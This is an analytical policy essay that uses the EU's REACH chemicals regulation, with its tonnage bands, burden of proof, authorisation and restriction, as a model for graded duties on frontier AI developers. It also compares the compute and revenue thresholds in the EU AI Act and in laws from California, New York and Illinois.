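# The REACH chemicals regime's graded duties as a model for escalating AI obligations

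## How REACH works and who must prove what

REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) is the European Union's main law on industrial chemicals. Its formal title is *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), and it has been in force since June 2007. Any company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance a year must gather data on it and send them to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Most substances face few duties beyond this. A substance with grave hazards may later need official permission for each use, and authorities can ban or limit any substance across the EU market if they show that its risk is unacceptable.

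Lawmakers who want to regulate frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time) face a similar problem. The companies that train the models know far more about them than a regulator does. Some models may turn out to be dangerous and many will not, so rules strict enough for the worst case would heavily burden the rest. One solution, used in REACH, is to start with modest duties for everybody and add to them as evidence of hazard comes in. How well that works depends a good deal on the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive.

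### The system before 2007

Before REACH, EU testing rules for chemicals depended on when a substance reached the market. A company that introduced a substance after September 1981 had to test it before selling more than 10 kilograms. Substances already on sale by then counted as "existing" and were exempt from these rules. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper that proposed REACH, put the number of new substances at about 2,700 and existing ones at 100,106. Companies still sold about 30,000 of the existing substances in volumes above one tonne, and existing substances made up more than 99% of the total volume on the market.

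National authorities had to assess existing substances one by one, and they made little progress. Concawe (2006), the European oil industry's association for environmental and health research, reported that since 1993 work had started on 141 of the roughly 2,700 chemicals with volumes above 1,000 tonnes a year. (The count of new substances is also about 2,700, by coincidence.) Authorities had finished only a fraction of the 141. The European Commission's *REACH in brief* (2007) reported that recommendations for reducing risk existed for "a limited number" of them.

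Much of the trouble came from a circular requirement. Authorities had to prove that an existing substance might present a serious risk before they could make a company test it, but, as the European Commission conceded, such proof was almost impossible without test results. Liability law did not solve the problem, because people who fell ill had to prove what had caused their illness and lacked the same test data.

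The burden of proof was only one cause of the slow progress. Concawe's *Developments related to the Existing Substances Regulation* (1999) lists others cited at the time: everyone had underestimated the work, money and staff were short, the priority list missed the substances that most needed attention, and the data requirements were too heavy. Concawe is an industry body, so it has its own reasons to complain about data requirements. But a staff shortage would slow any system in which officials do all the assessing, so the case for shifting the work to companies was partly about capacity.

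An AI law could create the same circular problem if it let a regulator order dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model can do something that could cause grave harm, such as help build a weapon) only once the regulator had good grounds to think a model dangerous. Often the evaluation results would be those grounds. The split by date is probably a smaller worry for AI than it was for chemicals, because developers replace their models quickly and an exemption for old ones soon matters less. The exception is models that anyone can download and keep using for years.

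### Hazard, exposure and risk

Benzene can cause leukaemia. This hazard is the same whether the benzene is in a sealed pipe or an open bucket. Exposure is the contact through which the hazard can do harm. A worker who breathes benzene vapour all day has a lot of exposure, while someone who lives near a well-sealed plant has very little. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm given the exposure, so it is high for the worker and low for the neighbour.

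In AI, the hazard might be a model's ability to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Exposure would then depend on who can use the model and what safeguards surround it. The risk would be much lower if twenty vetted researchers used the model under supervision than if anyone could download it.

The basic principle of the old chemicals law, as Concawe described it, was that authorities should base controls on a substance's actual risks rather than its intrinsic hazards. That may well be sensible for a ban, but it works badly as a condition for requesting information, because assessing risk requires information about exposure, and the industrial users who had that information had no duty to share it.

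REACH uses hazard for some decisions and risk for others. The chemical safety assessment, which a company must carry out for any substance it registers at 10 tonnes a year or more, starts with hazard. Article 14 requires the company to assess harm to people, physical dangers such as explosion, harm to the environment, and whether the substance persists and builds up in living things. The company must then estimate exposure and describe the risk only if it finds a hazard of a specified kind. An AI developer could work in the same order, first testing what the model can do with its safeguards off and then testing how far the safeguards and access limits restrict that ability.

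The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a model's hazard can change when somebody retrains it a little or connects it to new tools, while benzene's hazard stays the same. A model's exposure can also grow from a few testers to the whole world in an afternoon. A hazard finding for a model would therefore need to expire sooner than one for a chemical.

### One substance through the system

Under Article 1(3) of the European Union's REACH regulation, manufacturers, importers and industrial users are responsible for ensuring that the substances they make, sell or use do not harm health or the environment. Article 5, headed "No data, no market", helps enforce this general principle. For example, a company that wants to sell 50 tonnes a year of a new solvent may neither make it in the EU nor sell it there without a registration, where the law requires one.

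So the company registers by sending ECHA a dossier with the solvent's identity, uses, hazard classification, advice on safe use and study summaries. The amount of data required rises with the company's yearly tonnage. At 50 tonnes, the company must also submit a chemical safety report and apply the measures needed to control the risks it has found. Much of this evidence comes from animal tests. *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology* (Stoykova, 2025) reviews scientific criticism of how poorly such tests predict harm in humans, so a company can meet its burden of proof while the solvent's safety for people remains uncertain.

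Evaluation may follow. ECHA examines proposals for further tests and may check whether a dossier contains what the law requires. A member state can evaluate the substance itself when there are grounds to think it poses a risk, and can ask for data beyond the standard list if it gives reasons. Other member states may propose changes to a draft order. If their committee cannot agree unanimously on a disputed draft, the Commission takes over. The registrant must then supply the data by a set deadline. It may instead stop making or importing the solvent when it receives the draft, in which case the authorities can usually ask for nothing more. The member state has 12 months to finish its evaluation, after which the evaluation counts as finished even if the work is incomplete.

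If the data suggest that the solvent causes cancer, a member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, can prepare a dossier to identify it as a substance of very high concern (SVHC), a class that covers carcinogens and the other serious hazards in Article 57. If nobody comments, ECHA adds the substance to the Candidate List, the official list of SVHCs. If there are comments, the member states' committee must agree unanimously; otherwise the Commission decides. Once the substance is listed, anyone who supplies an article containing more than 0.1% of it by weight must give business customers enough information to use the article safely, and must answer a consumer's question about the substance within 45 days.

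Authorisation is the heavier step. ECHA recommends substances from the Candidate List for Annex XIV, the list of substances that companies may not use without permission, and the Commission decides with the member states. Each entry has a sunset date, after which use is illegal unless a company has applied in time or holds an authorisation. The number of entries must take account of how many applications ECHA can handle, so the pace of escalation depends on the agency's capacity as well as on hazard.

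An applicant can argue that it adequately controls the risk. This argument is unavailable for many substances, such as carcinogens for which nobody can establish a safe level of exposure. The applicant must then show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists. The EU courts have ruled on how strict this test is. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) and Committee for Socio-economic Analysis (SEAC) give opinions, and the Commission decides.

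For restrictions, the burden of proof falls on public authorities. A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares a dossier arguing that a substance poses a risk that existing measures do not adequately control and that calls for action across the EU. RAC gives an opinion on whether the proposed measure would reduce the risk appropriately, and SEAC gives one on its costs and benefits. The Commission then drafts the ban or limit, and the member states vote on it. A restriction binds every company in the market, including those that never registered the substance.

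### Who carries the burden

The table follows the articles of the regulation as the European Union enacted them.

| Step | What triggers it | Who must show what | Who loses if the evidence is unclear | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A company makes or imports one tonne or more a year | The company: the substance's properties, uses and safe handling | The company, in principle. In practice it can sell on a weak dossier until ECHA objects | Access to the market, with more data due as tonnage rises |
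| Evaluation | ECHA picks a dossier, or authorities have grounds to think the substance a risk | The company: that its dossier meets the requirements. The member state: why it needs more data | The company must fill gaps in its dossier, but the substance stays on sale meanwhile | Orders for data, and sometimes a proposal to list or restrict |
| Listing as an SVHC | A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, submits a dossier | The authority: that the substance has a hazard named in Article 57 | The authority. The substance stays off the list | Duties to inform customers, and possible selection for authorisation |
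| Authorisation | The Commission adds a listed substance to Annex XIV | The company: adequate control, or benefits above the risk and no suitable alternative | The company, though one that applied in time may continue until the decision | Time-limited permission with conditions, or an end to the use |
| Restriction | A member state or the Commission sees a risk that existing measures do not control | The authority: an unacceptable risk that calls for EU-wide action | The authority. There is no ban or limit | A ban or limit for every company in the EU |

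REACH shifted only part of the burden of proof from authorities to companies, though it is often said to have reversed it. The European Commission did intend a reversal, and in its 2003 impact assessment it complained that the old rules put too much onus on authorities to prove risk. As the table shows, companies carry the burden when they register a substance and when they seek authorisation. Authorities still carry it when they identify an SVHC and when they propose a restriction, and the two sides share it in evaluation.

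The precautionary principle, which underpins REACH under Article 1(3), somewhat reduces the amount of proof authorities need, though they must still provide it. In the White Paper, the European Commission took the principle to mean that officials should act once reliable evidence shows that a substance may do harm, even if the nature or size of the harm is uncertain.

Under REACH, a company bears the full burden of proof in authorisation only after authorities have met theirs at the listing stage, and authorities rely heavily on company data to do so. Companies can therefore benefit from supplying thin data, at least until someone notices and orders more. The incentive could be stronger with AI. A developer that makes little effort to draw out its model's abilities will get reassuring results, and the regulator will then struggle to show that the model has passed a capability threshold (a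 stated level of dangerous capability at which heavier duties begin). One remedy would be to treat a missing or inadequate evaluation as if the model had passed the threshold. Another would be to give the regulator enough access to run its own tests. REACH partly addresses this problem through compliance checks and orders for data, but an unanswered question about a hazard does not by itself put a substance on the Candidate List.

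Authorities also do not always have to take these steps in order. Under Articles 68 and 69, a member state can propose a restriction, such as a ban, on a substance that has never been listed or even registered. The Commission can restrict carcinogens and similar substances in consumer products without the usual dossier and committee opinions. A member state can also propose an SVHC listing without waiting for an evaluation, and if the EU has already classified the substance as, say, a carcinogen, the dossier can be little more than a reference to that classification. But once a substance is in Annex XIV, and so subject to authorisation, authorities may not introduce a new restriction on its use for the same hazards, except to deal with its presence in finished articles.

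This loose order seems worth copying for AI. If a regulator had to take every model through reporting, evaluation and a formal finding before it could limit a use, it would act too late against a fast-moving danger. A direct route to restriction lets the regulator act sooner in such cases, though under REACH the authority must then prove the risk.

### Earlier comparisons with AI

Dodds (2020) applied REACH directly to AI in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, a blog post he called a thought experiment. He proposed that companies register AI systems for well-defined applications such as facial recognition and self-driving vehicles, test them under agreed protocols, and share data and costs as companies registering the same chemical do. One difficulty he expected was that few applications may have data needs similar enough to make sharing worthwhile.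 The post covers only registration. Dodds describes the private sector as carrying the burden of demonstrating safety, which is only part of how REACH assigns that burden. He also raises the possible objection that society may simply want to ban some uses of AI, but REACH already has a procedure for bans.

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* starts from PFAS, a family of very persistent synthetic chemicals. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont saw signs of harm in rats, and the company suppressed the evidence while the chemicals spread into clothing, packaging and drinking water. The essay draws its lessons from American regulation rather than REACH. The main lesson is to separate risk assessment (judging how large a harm is and how sure anyone can be) from risk management (deciding what to do about it), because otherwise a political choice can pass for a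 scientific result. REACH makes a similar division on paper, with RAC and SEAC advising and the Commission deciding.

Both pieces are short essays, and neither explains in detail when European authorities have to prove their case. The essay on forever chemicals is more useful on where the analogy fails. The set of chemicals is reasonably finite, whereas new AI models keep appearing and a minor change can alter a model's safety. Limits on systems that produce text and images also raise questions of free expression that limits on industrial solvents do not. The DuPont case is relevant to any law that relies on companies for evidence, because they will often be the first to know of a hazard and have a reason to keep quiet about it.

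## How much evidence each duty should need

A cheap duty can be worth imposing on weak evidence, while an expensive one needs stronger evidence. Courts have long reasoned this way. In 1932 an American court faulted a tugboat's owner for not equipping it with a working radio receiver, although most tugs sailed without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) use the case in *Catastrophic Liability* to ask what precautions frontier AI developers owe the public.

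### A threshold for each duty

Suppose a model has a probability p of causing a loss L, and a duty that costs C would remove a share r of that loss. Without the duty, the expected loss is pL. The duty lowers it by prL, so it is worth imposing when prL is greater than C. Rearranged, this gives the probability that the duty needs:

p > C / (rL)

The table applies this to three AI duties and a loss of €10 billion. All the AI figures in this section are invented to show the arithmetic.

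| Duty | Cost | Share of the loss it removes | Probability of the loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting to a regulator | €1 million | 5% | 0.2% |
| Testing by outsiders | €20 million | 20% | 1% |
| A halt to release | €2 billion | 80% | 25% |

The required probability rises with cost, but it depends on cost relative to effect. If reporting removed only 0.1% of the loss, it would need a probability of 10%, ten times what testing needs. The table's figures are also for each duty imposed on its own. If testing is already in place, a halt only raises the share of the loss removed from 20% to 80%, so it needs a probability of 33%.

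REACH's duties differ in cost about as widely. The European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018) put the average cost of registering a substance for the 2013 deadline at about €153,000, and a single restriction can cost up to €100 million a year.

Grading also lets the lighter duties produce evidence for the heavier ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models would cause the loss if released. An outside test flags 80 of these dangerous models and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A flagged model then has about a 14% chance of being dangerous, which is well above the initial 1% but still too low to justify a halt. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the model, the chance would rise to 72%. For a model that passes the first test, the chance falls to about 0.2%, which justifies roughly no more than reporting.

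The second step assumes that errors in the two tests are unrelated, which is often doubtful. If both testers use the same weak methods to draw out a model's abilities, they will probably miss the same things.

### Why a cheap duty can be worthless

The value of a report or a test is the chance that it reveals a hazard, times the chance that someone acts on it, times the harm avoided by acting in time. The formula combines all of this in the single term r.

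Take the reporting duty again, for a model with a 1% chance of causing the €10 billion loss. If a report would reveal the danger in 20% of the cases where there is one, it has a 0.2% chance of revealing a danger. If someone acts in time on half of such warnings, and acting avoids half the loss, or €5 billion, the expected benefit is €5 million, five times what the duty costs.

If the regulator has so few staff that it acts on only 5% of warnings, the value of reporting falls to €500,000, half its €1 million cost. If nobody acts on any warnings, reporting has no value, and the duty isn't worth imposing however likely the harm is. The developer still spends the money, and the public may feel safer than it is.

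Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that Japan's system of nuclear oversight before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted while operators followed the formal procedures.

The first step in REACH seems to have worked fairly well. The European Commission compared the hazard labels that companies gave to 7,709 substances in 2005 and in 2016. The number labelled as causing cancer had risen by 2,043, almost a fourfold increase. A separate law on classification and labelling also changed in this period, so the increase can't all be attributed to REACH, though the Commission thought most of the new knowledge came from it.

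Official action did not speed up to match. Between 2008 and 2016 the EU adopted about 56 binding hazard classifications a year, compared with about 190 a year over the previous four decades. The comparison is rough, because the newer law focuses on the most serious hazards and each proposal gets closer scrutiny. But the Commission also cited member states' resources as a factor.

Companies can also act on what they learn, without waiting for a regulator. In a survey for the Commission, 53% of companies said they had improved their handling of workplace risks because of REACH. The figure is self-reported and may be too high, but it suggests that some of registration's benefit doesn't depend on officials acting. An AI developer could likewise fix a hazard it found through a mandatory test before the regulator reviewed the results. The law shouldn't rely on this where the fix would delay a profitable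 release.

### What registration cost and what it bought

Companies had to register existing substances by three deadlines, in 2010, 2013 and 2018, starting with the largest volumes. The European Commission put the cost of the first two at €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion, against a forecast of €1.7 billion. It described this as about 35% over the forecast, which is true of the lower figure, but the higher one is about 53% over. The two cost figures differ because of payments companies made to each other for existing test data, which are a cost to one firm and income to another.

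The Commission gave two reasons for the overrun. After the forecast, lawmakers had made data sharing compulsory, which added administrative work. Companies had also relied less than expected on computer models that predict toxicity from a molecule's structure.

All of these totals are based on surveys. The estimate for the 2010 deadline was €2.1 billion, with a plausible range of €1.1 billion to €4.1 billion. For 2013, consultants estimated €459 million from the answers of 86 of their 566 respondents, and the Commission acknowledged that the error could be large.

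The totals also leave out some costs. By 2016, companies had faced about €200 million in further costs for important data missing from their dossiers, which the European Commission said should count as registration costs. Nearly a third of companies reported being affected when a substance was withdrawn from the market because of registration costs, and small and medium-sized firms reported withdrawals more often than large ones. In 2003, the Commission had expected only 1–2% of substances to disappear, but admitted that it had no fully reliable way to estimate costs for the industries that buy chemicals. The share of companies affected can't be compared directly with the share of substances withdrawn, since one withdrawal can affect many customers, but the costs to customers remain largely uncounted.

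The evidence on benefits is much weaker. In the 2018 communication reproduced by EU Monitor, the European Commission claimed potential benefits of about €100 billion over 25 to 30 years. This figure is the sum of two estimates that predate the law. The Commission explained that the first, €50 billion for human health, came from an "illustrative scenario" in 2003. The second, up to €50 billion for the environment, came from a study completed in 2005. According to a campaign statement reposted by Pick-upau (2006), a Brazilian environmental group, that study assumed that REACH would cut the costs of chemical pollution by 10%. By 2018 the Commission had not re-estimated the total from observed results.

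Consultants estimated that registration brings €10 of benefit for every €1 of cost for substances made or imported at 1 to 10 tonnes a year. They assumed that each substance classified as a health hazard would prevent one case of disease a year, and that each one classified as toxic to aquatic life would lead to one kilometre of cleaner water. In effect, they assumed that someone always acts on the information, so the ratio is not evidence that people do.

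The benefits of REACH are hard to measure more accurately because some cancers take decades to appear, there is no comparable region without REACH, and workplace safety laws cover many of the same substances. But REACH plausibly pays for itself even if the €100 billion benefit estimate is far too high. In 2003 the Commission forecast a total cost of between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion. Even if the true cost were twice the upper figure, about a tenth of the claimed benefits would cover it. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from registration, because the estimate also includes the effects of bans and permissions.

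The European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of environmental groups, had a different complaint. In its *Position paper on the REACH review 2018* (2019), it objected that the Commission had run the review under a programme meant to reduce burdens on industry rather than burdens on health. Despite this framing, the Commission concluded that the costs seemed justified. But in any review, evidence of what companies spent on a dossier will be easier to collect than evidence of illness prevented, since nobody can report an illness they did not get.

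Later work has not closed the gap. *Development of REACH* (2021), published by the German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), reviews the literature on costs and benefits. *Advancing REACH*, Ökopol's summary of the study, lists the main benefit in that literature as the lower risk that results when hazardous substances are withdrawn or restricted, followed by better information.

An AI law could avoid some of this trouble by having the regulator record, from the start, how often a required test found a dangerous capability that the developer had missed, what anyone did about it, and how long they took. Within a year or two, these records would show whether the tests were finding anything and whether anyone was using the results, though they could not be used to value a catastrophe that never happened.

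### How the Court judged a registration duty

Courts require much less evidence than the threshold formula does. In 2009, the EU's Court of Justice considered a registration duty that several companies thought pointless (*SPCM*, C-558/07). REACH exempts polymers, the long-chain molecules found in plastics, from registration (the provision is quoted in the English High Court judgment published by The National Archives). But Article 6(3) requires companies that make or import polymers to register the monomers, the small molecules that link to form the chain, if these exceed certain amounts and no supplier has already registered them.

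The companies argued that monomers lose their individual chemical character once they have reacted, and that polymers are generally stable and safe. They said it made no sense to exempt the polymer but require registration of its monomers, and they called this duty disproportionate and discriminatory.

The Court disagreed. According to Heselhaus's case note, it ruled that the duty covers only the reacted monomers within polymers and breaches neither proportionality nor equal treatment. The Court gave lawmakers wide discretion in a technically complex field and asked whether the measure was manifestly inappropriate. It accepted that registration was an appropriate way to pursue REACH's aims, as the abstract in Ecolex, an environmental law database, also notes. In assessing the burden, it considered that the number of monomers is limited and that companies can share data to reduce costs.

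The EU could require companies to register monomers without showing that any particular monomer was dangerous. By the same reasoning, a duty on every frontier developer to report basic facts about its models would probably survive a legal challenge in the EU without proof that any one model was hazardous, provided the burden stayed modest. A halt to release would be harder to defend because it burdens the developer far more. The Court did not ask whether officials would make good use of the registrations, so passing the legal test does not show that a duty is useful.

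### When waiting for evidence is too late

The main objection to tying duties to evidence is that some harm cannot be undone. A regulator that waits for proof may not get it until a catastrophe happens. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a test later shows that the model can help build a weapon, nobody can recall the copies, so the test result is of little use in preventing harm.

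One could instead rely on liability, so that developers take care to avoid paying for harm. In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) prefer this to the EU's approach of setting duties in advance, which they consider complex and likely to discourage investment. Their position is reasonable for harms that a company can pay for, but weak for much larger ones, because a bankrupt developer pays nothing further. Kretschmer and colleagues themselves point out that human overseers may detect a bad outcome too late to prevent it.

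Some duties should apply by default, before there is evidence about the particular model. REACH does this by requiring registration at one tonne a year. Similarly, Kierans and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Neither trigger measures hazard, but both are easy to check and indicate that a closer look may be worthwhile.

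A default can also be a short delay. The flagged model described earlier has a 14% chance of being dangerous, which is too low to justify a permanent halt. It would still justify a three-month delay that cost €200 million and gave testers time to find out for certain. If the model is dangerous, halting it avoids €8 billion of harm at a cost of €2 billion, a net gain of €6 billion. A 14% chance of that gain is worth €840 million, over four times the cost of the delay. The delay is worthwhile only because release is irreversible. If the developer could withdraw the model as soon as the results came in, before any harm, it could release now and lose little.

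EU law leaves room for precaution of this kind. In *Afton Chemical Limited v Secretary of State for Transport* (2010), a case about limits on a metallic fuel additive, the Court of Justice accepted that lawmakers may restrict a product while the science remains uncertain. They must still assess the risk using the most reliable data available, and a purely hypothetical danger is not enough to justify a restriction. The European Commission found in 2018 that the precautionary principle underpinned REACH's procedures but that nobody had explicitly applied it.

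Most of the cost of a default duty comes from applying it to harmless models. Suppose 100 models a year met the trigger for the three-month delay and one of them was dangerous. Delaying them all would cost €20 billion and bring €6 billion in benefits. Delaying a model breaks even if it has about a 3% chance of being dangerous, so with these numbers the delay makes sense for a model that has failed a test but not for every new model. Delay can also do harm, for example if a model would have helped researchers find a medicine sooner.

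A probability threshold is hard to apply when the possible loss is very large. If the loss were €1 trillion instead of €10 billion, a probability of only 0.25% would justify a permanent halt. Nobody can reliably distinguish 0.25% from 0.025% for an event that has never happened, so the decision would depend heavily on whose guess the regulator used. Precautionary duties against such losses therefore need some other limit. One option is for the duty to expire unless the regulator renews it and explains what it has learned in the meantime.

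## Deciding who must register and what they must show

A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance in a year must register it under REACH, and it must submit more data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. REACH counts tonnage per company, so ten importers that each bring in 900 kilograms of the same solvent a year do not have to register it, although nine tonnes reach the market.

A law on frontier AI also needs a rule that a company can apply before anyone knows how dangerous its model is. Most lawmakers have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Compute is about as easy to count as tonnes, but it measures something quite different.

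### What each tonnage band adds

Article 12 of REACH links each tonnage band to an annex listing the data a company must submit. A company that moves up a band keeps its earlier requirements and adds those of the next annex.

| Yearly volume per company | Annex | What the company adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 tonnes | VII | Basic properties such as boiling point and flammability; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; mutations in bacteria; toxicity of one swallowed dose; short-term harm to water fleas and algae; biodegradability |
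| 10 to 100 tonnes | VIII | Mutations in mammalian cells; a 28-day dosing study; a first screen for harm to reproduction; short-term harm to fish; a chemical safety report |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes | IX | A 90-day dosing study; harm to the unborn; long-term harm to water life; build-up in living things |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | X | A fuller study of reproduction; long-term harm to soil and sediment life; in some cases a cancer study |

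From 100 tonnes, a company can register with proposals for the new tests instead of results, as Ireland's Health and Safety Authority explains. The European Union's *Annex X* also requires a timetable. Submitting proposals first lets ECHA prevent needless animal testing, but it also lets a company sell thousands of tonnes of a substance before anyone has done the most revealing studies. An AI law should not copy this for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

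Tonnage is a crude guide to risk, so REACH adjusts for it in the lowest band. For an existing substance at 1 to 10 tonnes, the European Union's *Annex VII* requires only the physical and chemical data, unless the substance meets the criteria in Annex III. A substance meets them if there are signs that it causes cancer or another grave harm, or if it has widely dispersed uses and there are signs of any health or environmental hazard. In either case, the company must submit the full set of data for the band.

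Companies must also hand over any relevant information they already have, even if it goes beyond the standard list, according to ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017). This rule is worth copying for AI, because without it a developer whose researchers had found a dangerous ability through an unusual test could file only the standard results.

Tonnage bands give companies a reason to stay just below a threshold, or to claim they do. According to APA Engineering, a compliance consultancy, a company that lowers its declared tonnage after receiving a draft ECHA decision must prove how much it made or imported in the last year.

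Under Article 23 of REACH, existing substances had to be registered in stages. The 2010 deadline covered substances at 1,000 tonnes or more. It also covered known carcinogens, mutagens and substances toxic to reproduction from one tonne, and substances very toxic to aquatic life from 100 tonnes. The 2013 deadline covered all other substances from 100 tonnes, and the 2018 deadline covered the rest.

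This order makes sense when one agency must deal with thousands of companies. AI has few frontier developers, so a law could bring them all in at once. The EU's AI Act instead gives models that were on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. This is simple for developers, but until then a widely used older model can be subject to fewer duties than a new one that hardly anyone uses.

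### The chemical safety report

The chemical safety report required from 10 tonnes usually depends on a derived no-effect level (DNEL), an exposure below which people should not be harmed. ECHA's *Reference DNELs derived for DEHP* gives these levels for DEHP, a plastic softener that harms reproduction. ECHA prepared them for companies seeking authorisation, but safety reports use the same method to derive DNELs.

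In a study of three generations of rats, a daily dose of 4.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight had no observed harmful effect. ECHA assumed that rats absorb 70% of what they swallow and people absorb all of it. It then divided by 4 because rats process chemicals faster for their weight, by 2.5 for other differences between rats and people, and by 10 for differences among people:

4.8 × 0.7 / (4 × 2.5 × 10) ≈ 0.034 milligrams per kilogram a day

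For a 60-kilogram adult, this no-effect level is about 2 milligrams a day. The company must then estimate the exposure from each use. The risk counts as controlled if exposure divided by the no-effect level is below 1 (Kreider and Williams, 2010). If one product exposes its users to 0.01 milligrams per kilogram a day and another to 0.05, the ratios are about 0.3 and 1.5. The company can support the first use, but for the second it must reduce the exposure, find better data that justify a different figure, or advise against the use.

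Each kind of harm has its own no-effect level, and a company must keep exposure below the lowest one. In an example by Little Pro (2016), a substance affects rats' adrenal glands above 30 milligrams per kilogram a day and their young above 80. The adrenal study lasted only 90 days, so its result is divided by an extra safety factor of 3. After all the safety factors, the no-effect levels are 0.1 for the adrenal glands and 0.8 for the young, so the exposure limit is 0.1.

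The safety factors are partly conventions. For workers, ECHA divides by 5 instead of 10 to account for differences among people, which by itself doubles the no-effect level. Schenk (2011) found that no-effect levels can differ from the EU's official workplace limits, and that the REACH guidance gives little numerical advice on when to depart from the default factors. For carcinogens with no known safe dose, ECHA's *Characterisation of dose/concentration-response for human health* (2010) provides for a derived minimal effect level, at which the risk is very low but not zero.

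### Sharing data and skipping tests

Companies that register the same substance must submit their hazard data jointly. One of them, the lead registrant, sends the study summaries and hazard classification for the whole group. The others each identify themselves and report their own volume and uses. A company may submit some of the data separately if sharing would cost it too much or reveal valuable secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of studies. ECHA's *Guidance on registration* (2021) explains these conditions.

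The closest AI equivalent is an open-weight model that many companies host. These companies could share one set of capability tests, and each could report its own safeguards and number of users. Developers of different models have less to share, but they could pool test questions and known ways of defeating safeguards.

Annex XI of the European Union's regulation also lets a company skip a standard test if existing evidence is good enough, if the test is technically impossible or, for some tests, if exposure is low enough. One common argument is read-across, which uses results from a chemically similar substance to predict the missing ones. The company must document why the two substances should behave alike, and the study it relies on must cover the effects the missing test would have measured. Read-across saves money and reduces animal testing, but companies have often claimed it on weak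 grounds.

A developer could make the same argument for a smaller, compressed copy of a model it has already tested, but the argument is much weaker for a more capable successor. Chemists can often tell from a molecule's structure that it is likely to be reactive, but nobody can reliably read a model's abilities from its weights. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models use dangerous tools in simulated tasks. It found that results varied between domains and between capabilities within a domain, so a good result for chemistry gives a developer little reason to skip the test for hacking.

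### Compute and revenue thresholds

REACH uses tonnage as a proxy for exposure, so a tonne of a mild detergent and a tonne of a potent carcinogen put a company in the same band. It relies on the data in the dossier to show how hazardous each substance is. Training compute is a proxy for capability, and so for hazard, but it doesn't measure exposure. A model that ten researchers use in a locked laboratory counts the same as one with a hundred million users if both were trained with the same amount of compute.

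The table shows how four laws use compute. It draws on the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, the text of California's act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Only the EU and California rules are in force so far. The New York date comes from IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois dates come from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

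| Law | Basic threshold | Threshold for heavier duties | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About 10^23 FLOP, for models that generate language, images or video | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California | More than 10^26 FLOP | The developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | In force since January 2026 |
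| New York | More than 10^26 FLOP | The same revenue test | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | More than 10^26 FLOP | The same revenue test | Mostly from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP in training a model, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for another reason, but the heavier duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on the developer, because the developer has the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but then it has to make the case itself.

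The revenue test mostly measures whether a company can afford the heavier duties, and it measures neither hazard nor exposure. REACH has no such test, so a small company owes the same data as a large one at the same tonnage. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argued that general thresholds based on the developer's characteristics are undesirable, but California's lawmakers added one to spare smaller companies. They acknowledged in the act that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that addressing these risks may require another law.

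The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models made by distillation, which means training a new model on a frontier model's output, if the compute for this cost more than $5 million. Lawmakers later replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended definition of a frontier model no longer mentions distillation, so a model cheaply distilled from a dangerous one can fall outside the law.

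### How well compute tracks danger

A given amount of compute produces a more capable model each year as training methods improve, whereas a tonne of solvent is the same amount as it was in 2007. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses more and more models that would once have been at the frontier. It also catches more models that are well behind the frontier, because developers are spending more on compute.

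Epoch AI, a research institute, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Only a handful exceed 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The EU's rules require the Commission to adjust its threshold when technology changes. Experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to an adjustment (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

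Whether a model crosses the EU threshold can depend on details that outsiders do not have, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows. It uses 49 billion parameters at a time, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek V4 is a good-enough model for almost nothing*, and SemiAnalysis lists its training data as more than 32 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Another 3 trillion tokens would put the model slightly above it, and the later training that this estimate leaves out might do the same.

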